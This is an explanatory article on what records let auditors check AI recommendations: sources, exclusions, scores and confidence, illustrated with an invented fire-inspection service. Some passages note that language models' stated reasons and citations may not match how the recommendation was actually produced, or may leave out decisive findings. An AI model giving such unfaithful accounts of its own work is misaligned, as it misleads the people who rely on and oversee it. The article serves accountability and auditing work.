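# Recording the sources, ranking, omissions and confidence behind AI recommendations

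## How an AI recommendation is produced and what an auditor needs to see

An AI recommendation is a proposal that a software system makes to a person, who then decides what to do. It may be a list of patients to see first or buildings to inspect. Each item or course of action the system could propose is an option. The system usually starts with far more options than anyone could read, discards most of them, ranks the rest and displays a handful. An auditor, here meaning anyone who later has to check the choice, needs to know how the system narrowed the options to that handful. This information is available later only if someone set the system up to record it while it ran.

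Such systems are in everyday use in 2026. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support software to the 1970s and names medicine as its most notable field outside the military. Radiology departments, for instance, run programs that move scans with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the reading list. In New York, street cameras record loud noises, software identifies them, and city staff review the recordings and decide whether to issue a summons (Route Fifty, *How NYC government is using AI*, 2026). That tool flags single cases and does not rank them. The best-known military example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. During preparations for the American strikes on Iran in February 2026, it reportedly generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *US used AI-powered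 system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) relays this from the Washington Post, which relied on unnamed sources. The use of such systems in targeting remains in dispute, and by late November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into a strike on a school in Minab (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a fire service keeps a register of 400 buildings, and each morning a system recommends five of them for inspection. One morning, the system drops 40 buildings because data about them are missing and another 60 because a rule excludes any building inspected within the past 24 months. It scores and ranks the remaining 300 and shows the top five to the duty officer. Nobody sees the scores of the other 295. Three weeks later, Building 217, one of the 40 dropped for missing data, burns.

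Real fire departments have taken similar approaches. By 2013, New York's fire department had a system that scored buildings on factors such as construction material, age, last inspection date and past violations, then scheduled inspections (GCN, 2013). For the fire department in Paterson, New Jersey, data-science fellows built a model that selects 100 properties a month, although DSSG Fellowship's *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections* still recommends validating it in the field.

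### From input data to decision

A run begins with input data. In the fire service, these are the register and whatever other agencies' databases hold on each building. The data change daily. Unless someone keeps a dated copy, an auditor who arrives three weeks later sees the current register, with some gaps filled and new inspections added, and cannot establish what data the system had. No later stage can recommend a building that is missing from the input data, and even a perfect log of the system's own operations would not include it. In Atlanta, the project behind *Firebird* (2016) found 19,397 inspectable commercial properties that the fire department had not previously identified.

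The system then assembles its candidate set, meaning all the options it has before it filters any out or cuts any off. For the fire service this is simply the register. An online shop or a document search has to retrieve its candidates from a much larger stock. One method, which *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, compares every item with the user and keeps those that are similar enough:

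C(u) = {i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ}

Here I is the whole stock, f_u and f_i are lists of numbers that represent the user u and the item i, and τ is the threshold. An item that falls just short of τ is removed at this step, before any ranking model scores it. Unless someone recorded the threshold and the versions of f_u and f_i, nobody can tell afterwards whether a missing item failed the comparison or was never in stock.

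Filters then remove options by rule, however those options might have scored. Many filters are a line or two of ordinary program code, and the people who wrote them may never have thought of them as decisions. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where those responsible for a system do not think to record part of the process because they do not realise that it matters for accountability. At this stage, the missing information is which rule removed each option.

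Scoring gives each remaining option a number. If the fire service stores only the five names, it loses the other 295 scores, and an auditor can't tell how narrowly the sixth building missed the list. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that discarding these scores is normal practice in industry. On the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, the ranking model scores hundreds of candidates per request. The engineers began to keep the 200 best of those that users never saw, each with its category, a timestamp and the component scores behind the total. They did this to recommend the items later, not to audit anything, but it raised total storage by only 0.46%. The engineers judged it infeasible to keep everything, so these records would not help an auditor who asked about a low-scoring item, but a service with 300 scores a day could keep them all.

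The final order of a list may differ from the order of the scores. Commercial systems commonly re-rank the results for business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetisation, as *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes. An option may therefore rank first because of a re-ranking rule rather than its score. Without the order from before re-ranking, an auditor will wrongly attribute the effect of that rule to the model.

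The way a recommendation is displayed is easy to overlook, but it changes the advice. An officer who sees five bare names gets different advice from one who sees the same names with scores, or with a red marker beside one of them. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records of what information users received and how the system presented it, as well as the model's inputs and outputs. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, which is work that depends on memory when no copy of the screen has been stored.

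The human decision comes last. The officer may take all five buildings, refuse one or send the inspectors somewhere else. An auditor needs a record of what the officer did, because daily practice tends to drift from the service's written procedure. The decision also determines what anyone can learn later. When the Paterson team ran its model over a past year, the monthly lists came to 1,200 properties. The department had inspected 344 of them and found severe violations in 29% of those. The condition of the other 856 is unknown, and the DSSG Fellowship warns against treating them as safe.

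Ordinary engineering is enough to record the stages of a recommendation. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) presents a research framework whose stages exchange data only through files: one for the item pool, one for the candidates and one for the final recommendations. The software can save each file, so researchers can restart a run from any stage. This is meant to speed up experiments, but an auditor could use the same files.

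### What inputs and final output leave open

Suppose the fire service logs only the 400 rows that went in each morning and the five names that came out. An auditor could not answer four questions from this log.

An auditor needs to know where each option came from. The row for the top building might contain a count of open violations, but it does not show which agency supplied the count, when, or whether someone merged two buildings' files along the way. That history is the option's provenance, and it precedes the logged input.

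The 400 rows and the five names don't show why the first name is ranked first, because many different formulas could produce the same list from the same data. One formula might give heavy weight to a building's age and another to its violations, and a re-ranking rule might have overridden either result.

The output leaves out 395 of the buildings in the input. Each is an omission, an option that could have reached the officer but did not. The system dropped 40 for missing data, removed 60 by rule and scored 295 without showing them, but the log does not distinguish between these groups. An auditor could identify the recently inspected buildings from their dates, but only if they knew about the 24-month rule and could be certain that it was in force and working that morning. Building 217 has a blank field in its logged row, and the blank alone does not show whether the system dropped the building,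 filled the gap with an average or gave it a low score.

A list of five names doesn't show how sure the system was. Adding their scores would only partly help, because the same score can deserve different degrees of trust. Fan and colleagues compared predicted with actual clicks on Taobao. Predictions were about 4% too high for categories of video that a user had recently been shown, and about 15% too high for categories new to that user.

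An auditor can run the system again on the stored inputs if someone kept the exact model, rules, settings and reference data used that morning, and if the program gives the same result twice. This requires the service to store much more than inputs and outputs. A rerun also cannot show what the officer saw or did.

Even detailed information about a single option may not be enough when the parts of a system interact. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender with nine retrieval methods, each of which returns up to 200 films. A fusion step merges the nine lists and keeps 200 films, and a ranking model orders these and shows the top ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* did not appear. Seven of the nine methods had retrieved it, and the ranking model had put it 15th. The researchers tested whether one of the two methods that had not retrieved the film contributed to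 its absence. Switching off that method alone changed nothing. Switching off three other methods instead also left the film off the list, but when the first method was switched off along with those three, *Mary Poppins* survived the fusion step and came sixth. Although the first method had never retrieved the film, it had been helping other films compete for the limited places.

An auditor could not have discovered this from the ten films displayed, the final score, or a list of the methods that nominated *Mary Poppins*. The example was not a one-off. Across 258,809 cases in three datasets, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsibility links that the full search found. This result depends on the researchers' own definition of responsibility and on a pipeline they assembled for the study, with few enough components to try every combination. But wherever places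 are limited, an option can miss out because of what happened to its rivals.

### Logs, records, documentation and explanations

People who ask for "the records" of an AI system may receive any of several things, and they serve different purposes.

A log is a series of entries recording events as they occur. For example, it might record that the system loaded the register at 05:00, applied a filter a second later and then sent a list to a screen. Engineers keep logs most often to find faults, and the entries about one recommendation may be scattered among thousands of unrelated ones.

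A recommendation record is the stored account of one recommendation, from its inputs to the person's decision. It draws on the log and refers to it, but an auditor can read it on its own. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency*, which is about institutional decisions in general, that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome but less often record the step between them, including which rule someone applied, to what, and with what limits. For the fire service, that step is narrowing 400 buildings to five.

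Documentation describes the system in general. Two common forms are the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created, and the model card, which reports a model's intended use and test results. An auditor can learn from documentation that the system excludes recently inspected buildings, but not that it excluded 60 on a given day, or even that the filter ran.

An explanation generated afterwards is one that a person or program produces once the output exists, such as a chart of the factors that raised a building's score. Such explanations help engineers find faults in a model, but Cobbe and colleagues object that trouble often starts outside the model, in the purpose people gave it or the assumptions they built in. In the fire example, for instance, a chart that explains the 300 scores cannot cover Building 217, which never received one. Brandes also argues that a later account may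 be accurate, but a reader has no way to distinguish it from a rationalisation. American courts similarly allow government agencies to elaborate on the reasons they gave when they acted, but not to add new ones.

### Scoring models and language models

How much a system can expose depends on the kind of model it uses. A scoring model takes one option or a list of options and returns numerical scores. Its designers can store every option and score, and often the components of each score. An auditor can then examine the exact cut-off between the fifth building and the sixth.

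A language model works differently, producing its answer piece by piece. If it is asked for five buildings to inspect, it writes five names. There is no set of rejected options to store unless its designers give it a list to choose from or make it write a longer one first. The designers can keep the full instruction, any documents the system retrieved, the model version and settings, and the text it produced. Some suppliers also release the probability of each piece of text, but this measures how likely the wording was, not how likely the building is to burn.

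A language model will also give reasons on request, and suppliers advertise this. Wood and colleagues note that Palantir says users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining sensor data, can ask in plain English for clarification of the system's outputs. But these reasons are also generated text, and they are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the recommendation. The mismatch can be greater when a scoring model orders the options and a language model writes the sentence beside each one. The officer may then read that a building tops the list for its repeated violations when most of its score came from its age. To catch this, an auditor needs the sentence, the components of the score, and a note of which model produced each.

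## Deciding what the record must contain

A fire service can't store everything about a run, and an auditor could do little with a mass of unsorted data, so someone has to decide what goes into the recommendation record. It is sensible to start with the people who will read it, such as a duty officer checking yesterday's list, an investigator after a fire, or the owner of a building that the system passed over.

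Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it meets two conditions. First, a reader with only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, know its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Second, the record must be true. If nobody can re-derive the decision because part of it rested on a person's judgement, the record meets the first condition by saying so plainly.

Limits are on the list because people read too much into short labels. In Brandes's examples, people take "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". In a fire service, people could easily take "not recommended" to mean "safe".

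### Ten questions

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and defends each in the same way, by showing what a reader can no longer do if the record answers only the other nine.

| Question | What a reader loses without the answer | In the fire example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging | The system proposed a building for inspection today |
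| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explaining, knowing the limits | 300 scored buildings competed for five places |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging | That morning's copy of the register |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explaining, challenging | The duty officer, on the system's advice |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging | The scoring formula and the cut-off at five |
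| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four uses | Inspect, today |
| 7. What does that status not establish? | Knowing the limits | That the buildings left off the list are safe |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Knowing the limits, challenging | The building's register entries are correct |
| 9. Can anyone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-deriving | A program can repeat the scores but not the officer's judgement |
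| 10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenging | An owner can report wrong data to the prevention office |

The second question also helps a service decide when such a record is worth making. If nothing was open, an ordinary log entry is enough. Brandes accepts that other people might divide the subject into different questions. He also wrote these questions with his own earlier record format in mind, so their fit with that format is not evidence for them.

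The ten questions leave a gap because each record covers the status of only one item. A fire service that followed the scheme would produce five good records every morning, one for each recommended building, but none for Building 217, because nobody had proposed anything about it. The service can close the gap by treating the whole run as the decision and the exclusions as part of the result.

### What a check of the record can show

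Brandes separates four properties that people tend to confuse. Conformance is what a program can check from the record alone, such as whether every field is filled in and whether a rule cites only evidence the record lists. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. The merits are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record may document a bad decision, and people can then use it to find the mistake.

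One of Brandes's constructed cases shows this last point. Under the rule in this case, a change to a clinical trial's main outcome counts as important if it was made after enrolment began, but a system wrongly applies the rule to an earlier change. The record is truthful and complete. A reader who applies the rule to the recorded dates will find the error, although no general-purpose check would.

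Brandes tested how much a program can catch by making 164 damaged copies of three invented records, each with a single defect. Schema validation, which tests whether a file has the required structure, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which Brandes had emptied a field, deleted a field needed in the record's domain, or broken a link between two parts. Three additional checks caught these. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so the totals don't show how often validation would catch errors in real records.

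His other results don't depend on that mix of defects. The validator accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Five sample records that came with the format passed every check even though they were template text. They gave the same route for challenging a disputed data label as for challenging the admission of a piece of software.

Brandes then turned to a format he had not designed, the one used in the EU's public database of content restrictions. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that host users' content must give a statement of reasons when they restrict it, and online platforms also file these statements in the database. The format's 35 attributes fully cover four of the ten questions (the material, the decider, the rule and the result) and partly cover two more. The format has no place for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction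 depends on, whether anyone can re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it.

Platforms could still cover those four points in free text, so Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Only two addressed any of the four. In 18, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts.

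The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from one day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person has repeated the work. The database also holds only the public versions, while the statement sent to the affected user must by law explain how to seek redress. Even so, the fire service should expect staff to enter something in a compulsory field, and should have a person read a sample of the entries.

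### Why the record must date from the decision

Brandes traces the American rule against adding new reasons later through three Supreme Court cases. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency itself relied on. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), it said that if the agency's explanation is too thin to review, the remedy is to get a fuller one from the agency. The Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), confining review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". It reasoned that the rule makes agencies answerable for their decisions and spares litigants and courts from having to address reasons that keep changing.

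This rule binds federal agencies and may never cover a local fire service's records, but its reasoning still applies. If the service waits until Building 217 has burned to write its account of the morning, the writer will already know which building mattered, and even an honest writer may make events seem tidier than they were.

English law creates a similar need for records although, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, it imposes no general duty to give reasons. Courts examine the process, including whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Checking this for an automated list requires evidence of what information the system had at the time.

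The system should therefore write the record as it issues the recommendation. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, although a timestamp can be false. Some facts, such as the inspectors' findings, arrive later. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) proposes sealing the original record and adding later facts as separate entries linked to it, so that an auditor can distinguish the information the service had that morning from what it received afterwards.

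### Other frameworks and what they record

Several other frameworks address the same problem, but each calls for records of something different. Reviewability, the approach proposed by Cobbe and colleagues, covers the whole life of a decision-making system. They divide it into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and twelve steps, and ask the organisation to choose suitable records for each. At the procurement step, for example, the fire service would keep the supplier's contract and check that it allows an audit. The information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever will hold the organisation to account. Cobbe and colleagues leave record formats to future guidance, so a service that adopts their method still has to write its own field list.

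Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, follow data as it moves between systems and point out that people usually lose sight of it once it crosses a boundary between software components or organisations. The count of violations in the fire register could lose its history this way. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, say a record of this movement can include how each component processed the data, who supplied and received it, and the configuration at the time. Such a record would give an auditor good evidence about the count, but it would not explain why the building came third or why another building was absent.

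In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) considers the system as a whole. Kroll uses "traceability" to mean establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. An investigator could use such records to find out why the service adopted a 24-month exclusion rule. Kroll's principle for connecting records to the goals of governance is broader than a format for recording one recommendation.

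Solozobov's Decision Event Schema is closer to a ready-made form. Each record describes one automated decision in six groups of fields: the inputs and their context, the logic, the connections to other systems, indicators of quality, any human override, and the time. Each input can carry its source and version, and the quality group can hold a confidence score and the date of the last calibration. If a person overrides the system, the record must include both outputs, who made the change and why.

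But only ten fields are compulsory, and they cover little more than an identifier, the type of decision, the output, the time and whether a person intervened. A valid record can therefore omit the inputs, the model version and the confidence score. There is an optional field for alternative outputs but none for an option's rank or the reason the system excluded it, so a fire service would have no standard place to record the 40 buildings with missing data.

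*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates why the logic group matters. A fraud model scores a payment at 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for review, so the payment goes through. If it later proves fraudulent, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. Many logs would let the investigator replay the decision but not judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold.

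The schema is still a proposal, and Solozobov (2026) acknowledges in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* that the papers behind the schema have not been peer reviewed. By Solozobov's own assessment, purely rule-based systems can fill five of the six groups by design, while systems of cooperating AI agents cannot fully fill any.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that records events in the life of a language model, such as training, testing, release and configuration changes. It gives human approvals and waivers the same standing as technical events. In one invented scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version was live, which prompt templates it used and who had approved its release. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge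 that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

### What law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

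An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, so organisations should check its starting date separately.

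The general wording of Article 12 does not mention the source of an option, its rank, what the system left out or how confident it was. Solozobov judges that the ten compulsory fields of his schema would satisfy the basic duty to record events automatically, but that identifying risky situations would take a fuller record. He also reads the article as requiring tamper resistance, although the passage he quotes does not mention it. On his reading, a supplier could meet the basic duty without recording why Building 217 was missing.

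Article 86 comes closer to covering ranking, because the main elements of a decision would normally include the reasons for it. It would probably not help the owner of Building 217, who had no decision to ask about.

Two new standards could supply the missing detail: ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European text on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025, so a buyer who writes either into a contract should name the exact edition. Older standards are more general. NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, requires a record of the type, time, source and outcome of an event and the identity of those involved, but Solozobov notes that it provides no data model.

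The table compares how far each instrument reaches into the four records that an auditor of recommendations needs.

| Instrument | Unit recorded | Provenance | Ranking | Omission | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandes's ten questions | One status of one item | Partly: the source of the evidence | Partly: the rule and its application | No | Partly: dissent and open questions, in words |
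| Cobbe and colleagues | A decision process, by stage | Yes, without a set format | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
| Singh and colleagues | Data flows between systems | Yes | No | No | No |
| Solozobov's schema | One automated decision | Yes, in optional fields | Partly: score and rules, without rank | Partly: alternatives, without reasons | Yes, in optional fields |
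| Ojewale and colleagues | Events in a model's life | Partly: models and datasets | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events in a high-risk system | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of one decision | Not named | Partly | Not named | Not named |

These instruments are weakest on omissions. A service could comply fully with any one of them and still be unable to explain what happened to Building 217.

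### A field list for the fire service

The list below combines Brandes's questions with the parts of a run that his scheme doesn't cover. It is for a system in which a scoring model ranks the buildings and a language model writes one sentence beside each of the five displayed. The identifiers are invented.

| Field | Entry for the morning in the example |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | FS-1042, written at 05:01 as the system issued the list |
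| Question | Which five buildings should inspectors visit today? |
| Responsible person | Head of fire prevention, who approved the system for this use |
| Data version | Register copy R-1042, taken at 05:00, with the supplier and date of each value |
| Model version | Risk model 3.2 |
| Rule version | Rule set 7: drop buildings with missing data, drop buildings inspected within the past 24 months, show five |
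| Prompt version | Prompt 4, with the name, version and settings of the language model |
| Candidate set and omissions | 400 buildings: 40 dropped for missing data (including Building 217), 60 dropped by the 24-month rule, 295 scored but not shown, 5 shown. A linked file gives the reason for each building |
| Ranking | Linked file with all 300 scores, their components, and the order before and after any re-ranking |
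| Uncertainty | Linked file stating what the scores mean, any probability the system gave, and the date of the last comparison with real outcomes |
| Display | Copy of the officer's screen, including the five sentences |
| Limits | The list does not show that the other 395 buildings are safe. The system did not score 100 of them |
| Conditions | Valid for today's inspections, as long as the register entries are correct |
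| Repeatability | The scores are repeatable from the stored versions. The sentences may come out differently. The officer's judgement is not repeatable |
| Challenge | Owners, tenants and crews can report wrong data to the prevention office |
| Decision | Linked entry, added when the officer acts: the choice, the time, the reason and a staff code |
| Retention | Three years, with personal data in a separate store |

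An auditor can read the main record in a few minutes and open the linked files when necessary. Two people might understand an entry differently, so the service should define each field in writing. For instance, "missing data" could mean that one required value was blank or that the whole row was blank.

The four version identifiers are useful only if an auditor can retrieve the content they refer to. *The Missing Layer* (2026) describes the task as two lookups, from the record to an identifier and from the identifier to stored content backed by a responsible authority. If the service overwrites rule set 7 when it introduces rule set 8, an auditor cannot use the number 7 in an old record to find out which buildings the rules excluded. The same problem arises when someone edits a prompt in place, or when a supplier changes a hosted language model without changing its name. The service may be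 unable to keep a hosted model, in which case the repeatability field should record this.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Storage is rarely a problem for a system that runs once a day. Solozobov estimates that a full record in his schema would take 5 to 20 kilobytes and a minimal one 200 to 500 bytes, though he has not measured a working system. The fire service's linked files would be larger. If the data, scores and reasons for each building took 2 kilobytes, a morning's run would take about 800 kilobytes and a year's runs less than 300 megabytes.

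Deciding how much to record is harder for fast systems. Solozobov expects full records to reduce the throughput of tamper-evident logging by a factor of 10 to 50, and proposes three levels of detail. Every decision gets at least a minimal record. Decisions with low confidence or above a set level of risk get a more detailed one, and the most serious or anomalous decisions get a full record.

This saves space, but it can lose the cases that this kind of audit is for. In the example, nothing that morning would have triggered a fuller record. The system never scored Building 217, so it registered no uncertainty about it. A service that has to save space should therefore also keep full records for a random sample of ordinary runs, and the list of exclusions for every run.

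Keeping more also carries risks. Cobbe and colleagues warn that investigators may have too much to sift through, and that detailed records can expose the people in them or attract the interest of law enforcement. The fire register may contain the names of owners and notes about vulnerable tenants. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. If the model does not use an owner's name, the recommendation record should not include it, and a building number is enough.

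For personal data that the system uses, Solozobov recommends storing a hash, a short code computed from the value. An auditor who obtains the original value elsewhere can confirm that it matches. But someone could work out a value with few possibilities, such as a yes or no, by hashing each one. Nobody can rerun the model on hashes either, so a service that wants replay needs to keep the real values somewhere. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with links to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The service can also encrypt the personal data and destroy the key when it has to erase that data, which leaves the rest of the record intact.

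The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, and it is too short for many uses. Building 217 burned three weeks after the run, so even a short retention period would have covered it. But the 24-month rule can keep a building off the list for up to two years, and if the building burns near the end of that time, an investigator will want to know which rule and which inspection date removed it. Keeping the records for three years leaves some time for the investigation. The service should keep the old models, rules and prompts for just as long.

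## Recording where each option came from

The fire service's field list has half a line on provenance, for the supplier and date of each value in the register copy. Recording these means tracing each value back through every program and organisation that handled it.

### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, gives a way to record such a history for any subject. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a building or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when a program merges two databases. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

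The words "fixed aspects" are there because things change. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. It is one car, but the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities in the model. Likewise, the fire register at 05:00 on the morning of the run and the register three weeks later are different entities.

Seven relations connect the types. Suppose Building 132 topped the list that morning with a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data behind the score included three open violations. Its provenance could look like this:

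| PROV relation | Entry for Building 132 |
|---|---|
| Was attributed to | The count of three open violations comes from the city's buildings department, which confirmed it 11 weeks before the run |
| Used | The nightly merge read the department's count at 02:00 |
| Was generated by | The merge wrote a new register entry for the building at 02:04, the date of last update |
| Was derived from | The "open violations" value in the entry is the department's count, matched to the building by address |
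| Was informed by | The scoring run, just after 05:00, read the entry that the merge had written |
| Was associated with | Risk model 3.2 carried out the scoring run and produced the score of 0.81 |
| Acted on behalf of | The model ran under the authority of the head of fire prevention |

An auditor can work through this table from the bottom up. If inspectors find no violations at Building 132, the auditor can trace the score back to the register entry, and then to the merge, where the software may have confused two buildings at one address. The service can also add detail, such as recording in the link between the model and the scoring run which plan the model followed (here, rule set 7). PROV can also describe where the provenance record itself came from, such as which program wrote it and when.

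### What to record about each source

PROV lets its users decide which facts to record. American intelligence agencies have had a rule about this since at least 2007, because their reports also combine information from many people. The rule is Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), and its current edition is *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

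Each entry should identify its source precisely enough for someone else to find it. ICD 206 calls for the originator, an identifier that lets a reader retrieve the source, the title, the date and the page. It also calls for analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. By that standard, the entry for the violations at Building 132 should give the number of the buildings department's report rather than "fire register", because the register only repeats the violations.

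ICS 206-01, a supplement to the directive, covers data that a company has gathered from others and resold, which needs more detailed sourcing. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must state who owns or created the original data, where it is stored and what changes the company made to it.

Every fact also needs two dates, one for when somebody last established it and one for when the system retrieved it. The merge updated the entry for Building 132 on the morning of the run, but the violations in it were 11 weeks old. If the record holds only the date of the update, each update makes old facts look new. ICD 206 requires a note on any source whose information dates from a significantly different time than its publication.

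The record should list everything that people or software did to a value between the source and the model. If a program fills a blank with the average for similar buildings, that average looks like a measurement unless the program marks it. Keeping the original value beside the changed one takes little effort and saves an auditor from reversing the calculation.

The record should state whether the system retrieved, computed or composed each item. In the fire example, the system retrieved the address of Building 132 from the register, a scoring model computed the score of 0.81, and a language model composed the sentence beside it. A language model can compose an option that isn't based on any document, and the correct entry is then "composed, no source". If software later finds a matching document and attaches it as the source, the record is wrong, because the option did not come from that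 document.

ICS 206-01 takes a similar approach to AI output. Federal News Network reported that the standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how intelligence officers should cite both classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research describes the standard as treating an AI tool as a source, so the reader needs to know the tool's version, settings and known weaknesses.

Some sources change or disappear. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep a record of such a source for at least a year. If a report's judgements hold for a stated period, agencies must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without its full sourcing but must issue a complete version within 30 days. An automated system does not need this allowance, because it can record each source as it reads it.

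### How much detail to attach

Hospitals store a very large number of entries and have to decide how much of this to keep with each one. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, put forward a draft guide to AI transparency for ballot in January 2026. The draft's *General Guidance* describes four levels of detail.

The simplest record is a tag showing that AI influenced all or part of an entry. The tag does not show how AI influenced it or whether a clinician reviewed the result. A hospital can add the model's name and version, and then the data sources, including the prompt, the patient data and any clinical guidelines supplied. Once the sources are listed, a reader can also see what data the model did not have. The most detailed record adds the people and systems involved and their roles. In one of HL7's examples, an AI system interprets a laboratory result and writes a care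 plan. The record links both outputs to the AI system as author, the clinician as verifier, the prompt, and the documents the system received.

HL7 warns that the fullest level is very verbose and may not be justified after the first period of use. Recording less from then on is reasonable for a hospital, but it would leave little detail for investigating a fault that emerges in the second year.

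### Retrieved, supporting and influential sources

People readily take a list of what went into a recommendation to mean more than it does, even when the record follows all this advice. A source's appearance beside a recommendation could mean that the system retrieved it, that it supports the adjacent sentence, or that it influenced the choice. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

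PROV requires some form of influence before one entity counts as derived from another, but it does not specify how to establish that influence. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. In the table for Building 132, software can log "used" as a fact. "Was derived from" is safe where a program copied a number from one field to another. Recording that the building's first place "was derived from" the violations would be much harder to justify.

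ICD 206 makes a similar distinction for human analysts, who must cite a source when they name it in the text or when a specific judgement depends on it. They may list background material separately, with a short explanation of why each item is there. An analyst can at least say in good faith which sources a judgement depended on, but a language model's citations, like its reasons, are generated text and don't provide the same assurance.

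The log can show that a system retrieved a document, but a person has to compare the cited passage with the sentence that cites it to check whether the passage supports the sentence. The record should therefore point to the passage, not just the document. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (2026), Alu and Oluwadare criticise systems that attach evidence after the reasoning has taken place. They propose restricting the model to verified sources and logging the path from retrieval to answer. They have not built the system, and they list the fidelity of citations among the difficulties it would face.

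They also cite Hurt and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering system, in which physicians rated its answers as well supported by citations. Such a rating can't show whether the system would have given the same answer without the cited guideline.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, make the same point about medical agents built on language models. The transcript shows what such an agent did, but the agent's explanation may omit the findings that led to the decision. Linking each reasoning step to a medical source does not solve this, because the link does not show how the individual patient's findings affected the outcome.

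Failure rates depend on the model, the prompt and the documents, so the fire service should measure its own. Each month, a member of staff could draw 50 of the roughly 150 sentences that the language model wrote, compare each with the register fields it cites, and then test whether the cited facts influenced the ranking. The service should report the two failure rates separately, because a sentence can pass one check and fail the other. For example, "Building 132 has repeated violations" is true and supported by the register, but the building might have ranked first without them.

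### The removal test

To test influence, an auditor can run the system again without one input and see whether the recommendation changes. If f is the system's score, x the recorded input, and x₋ₛ the same input without source s, then the effect of the source is

Δₛ = f(x) − f(x₋ₛ)

The auditor should begin by rerunning the original input unchanged. If this does not reproduce the recorded score, either the stored versions are incomplete or the system's output varies between runs. Bao and colleagues measured this variation by asking their system the same treatment questions twice about the same patients. Its probabilities moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat crossed the 0.5 threshold. If removing a source changes the score by a similar amount, that does not show that the source affected the score.

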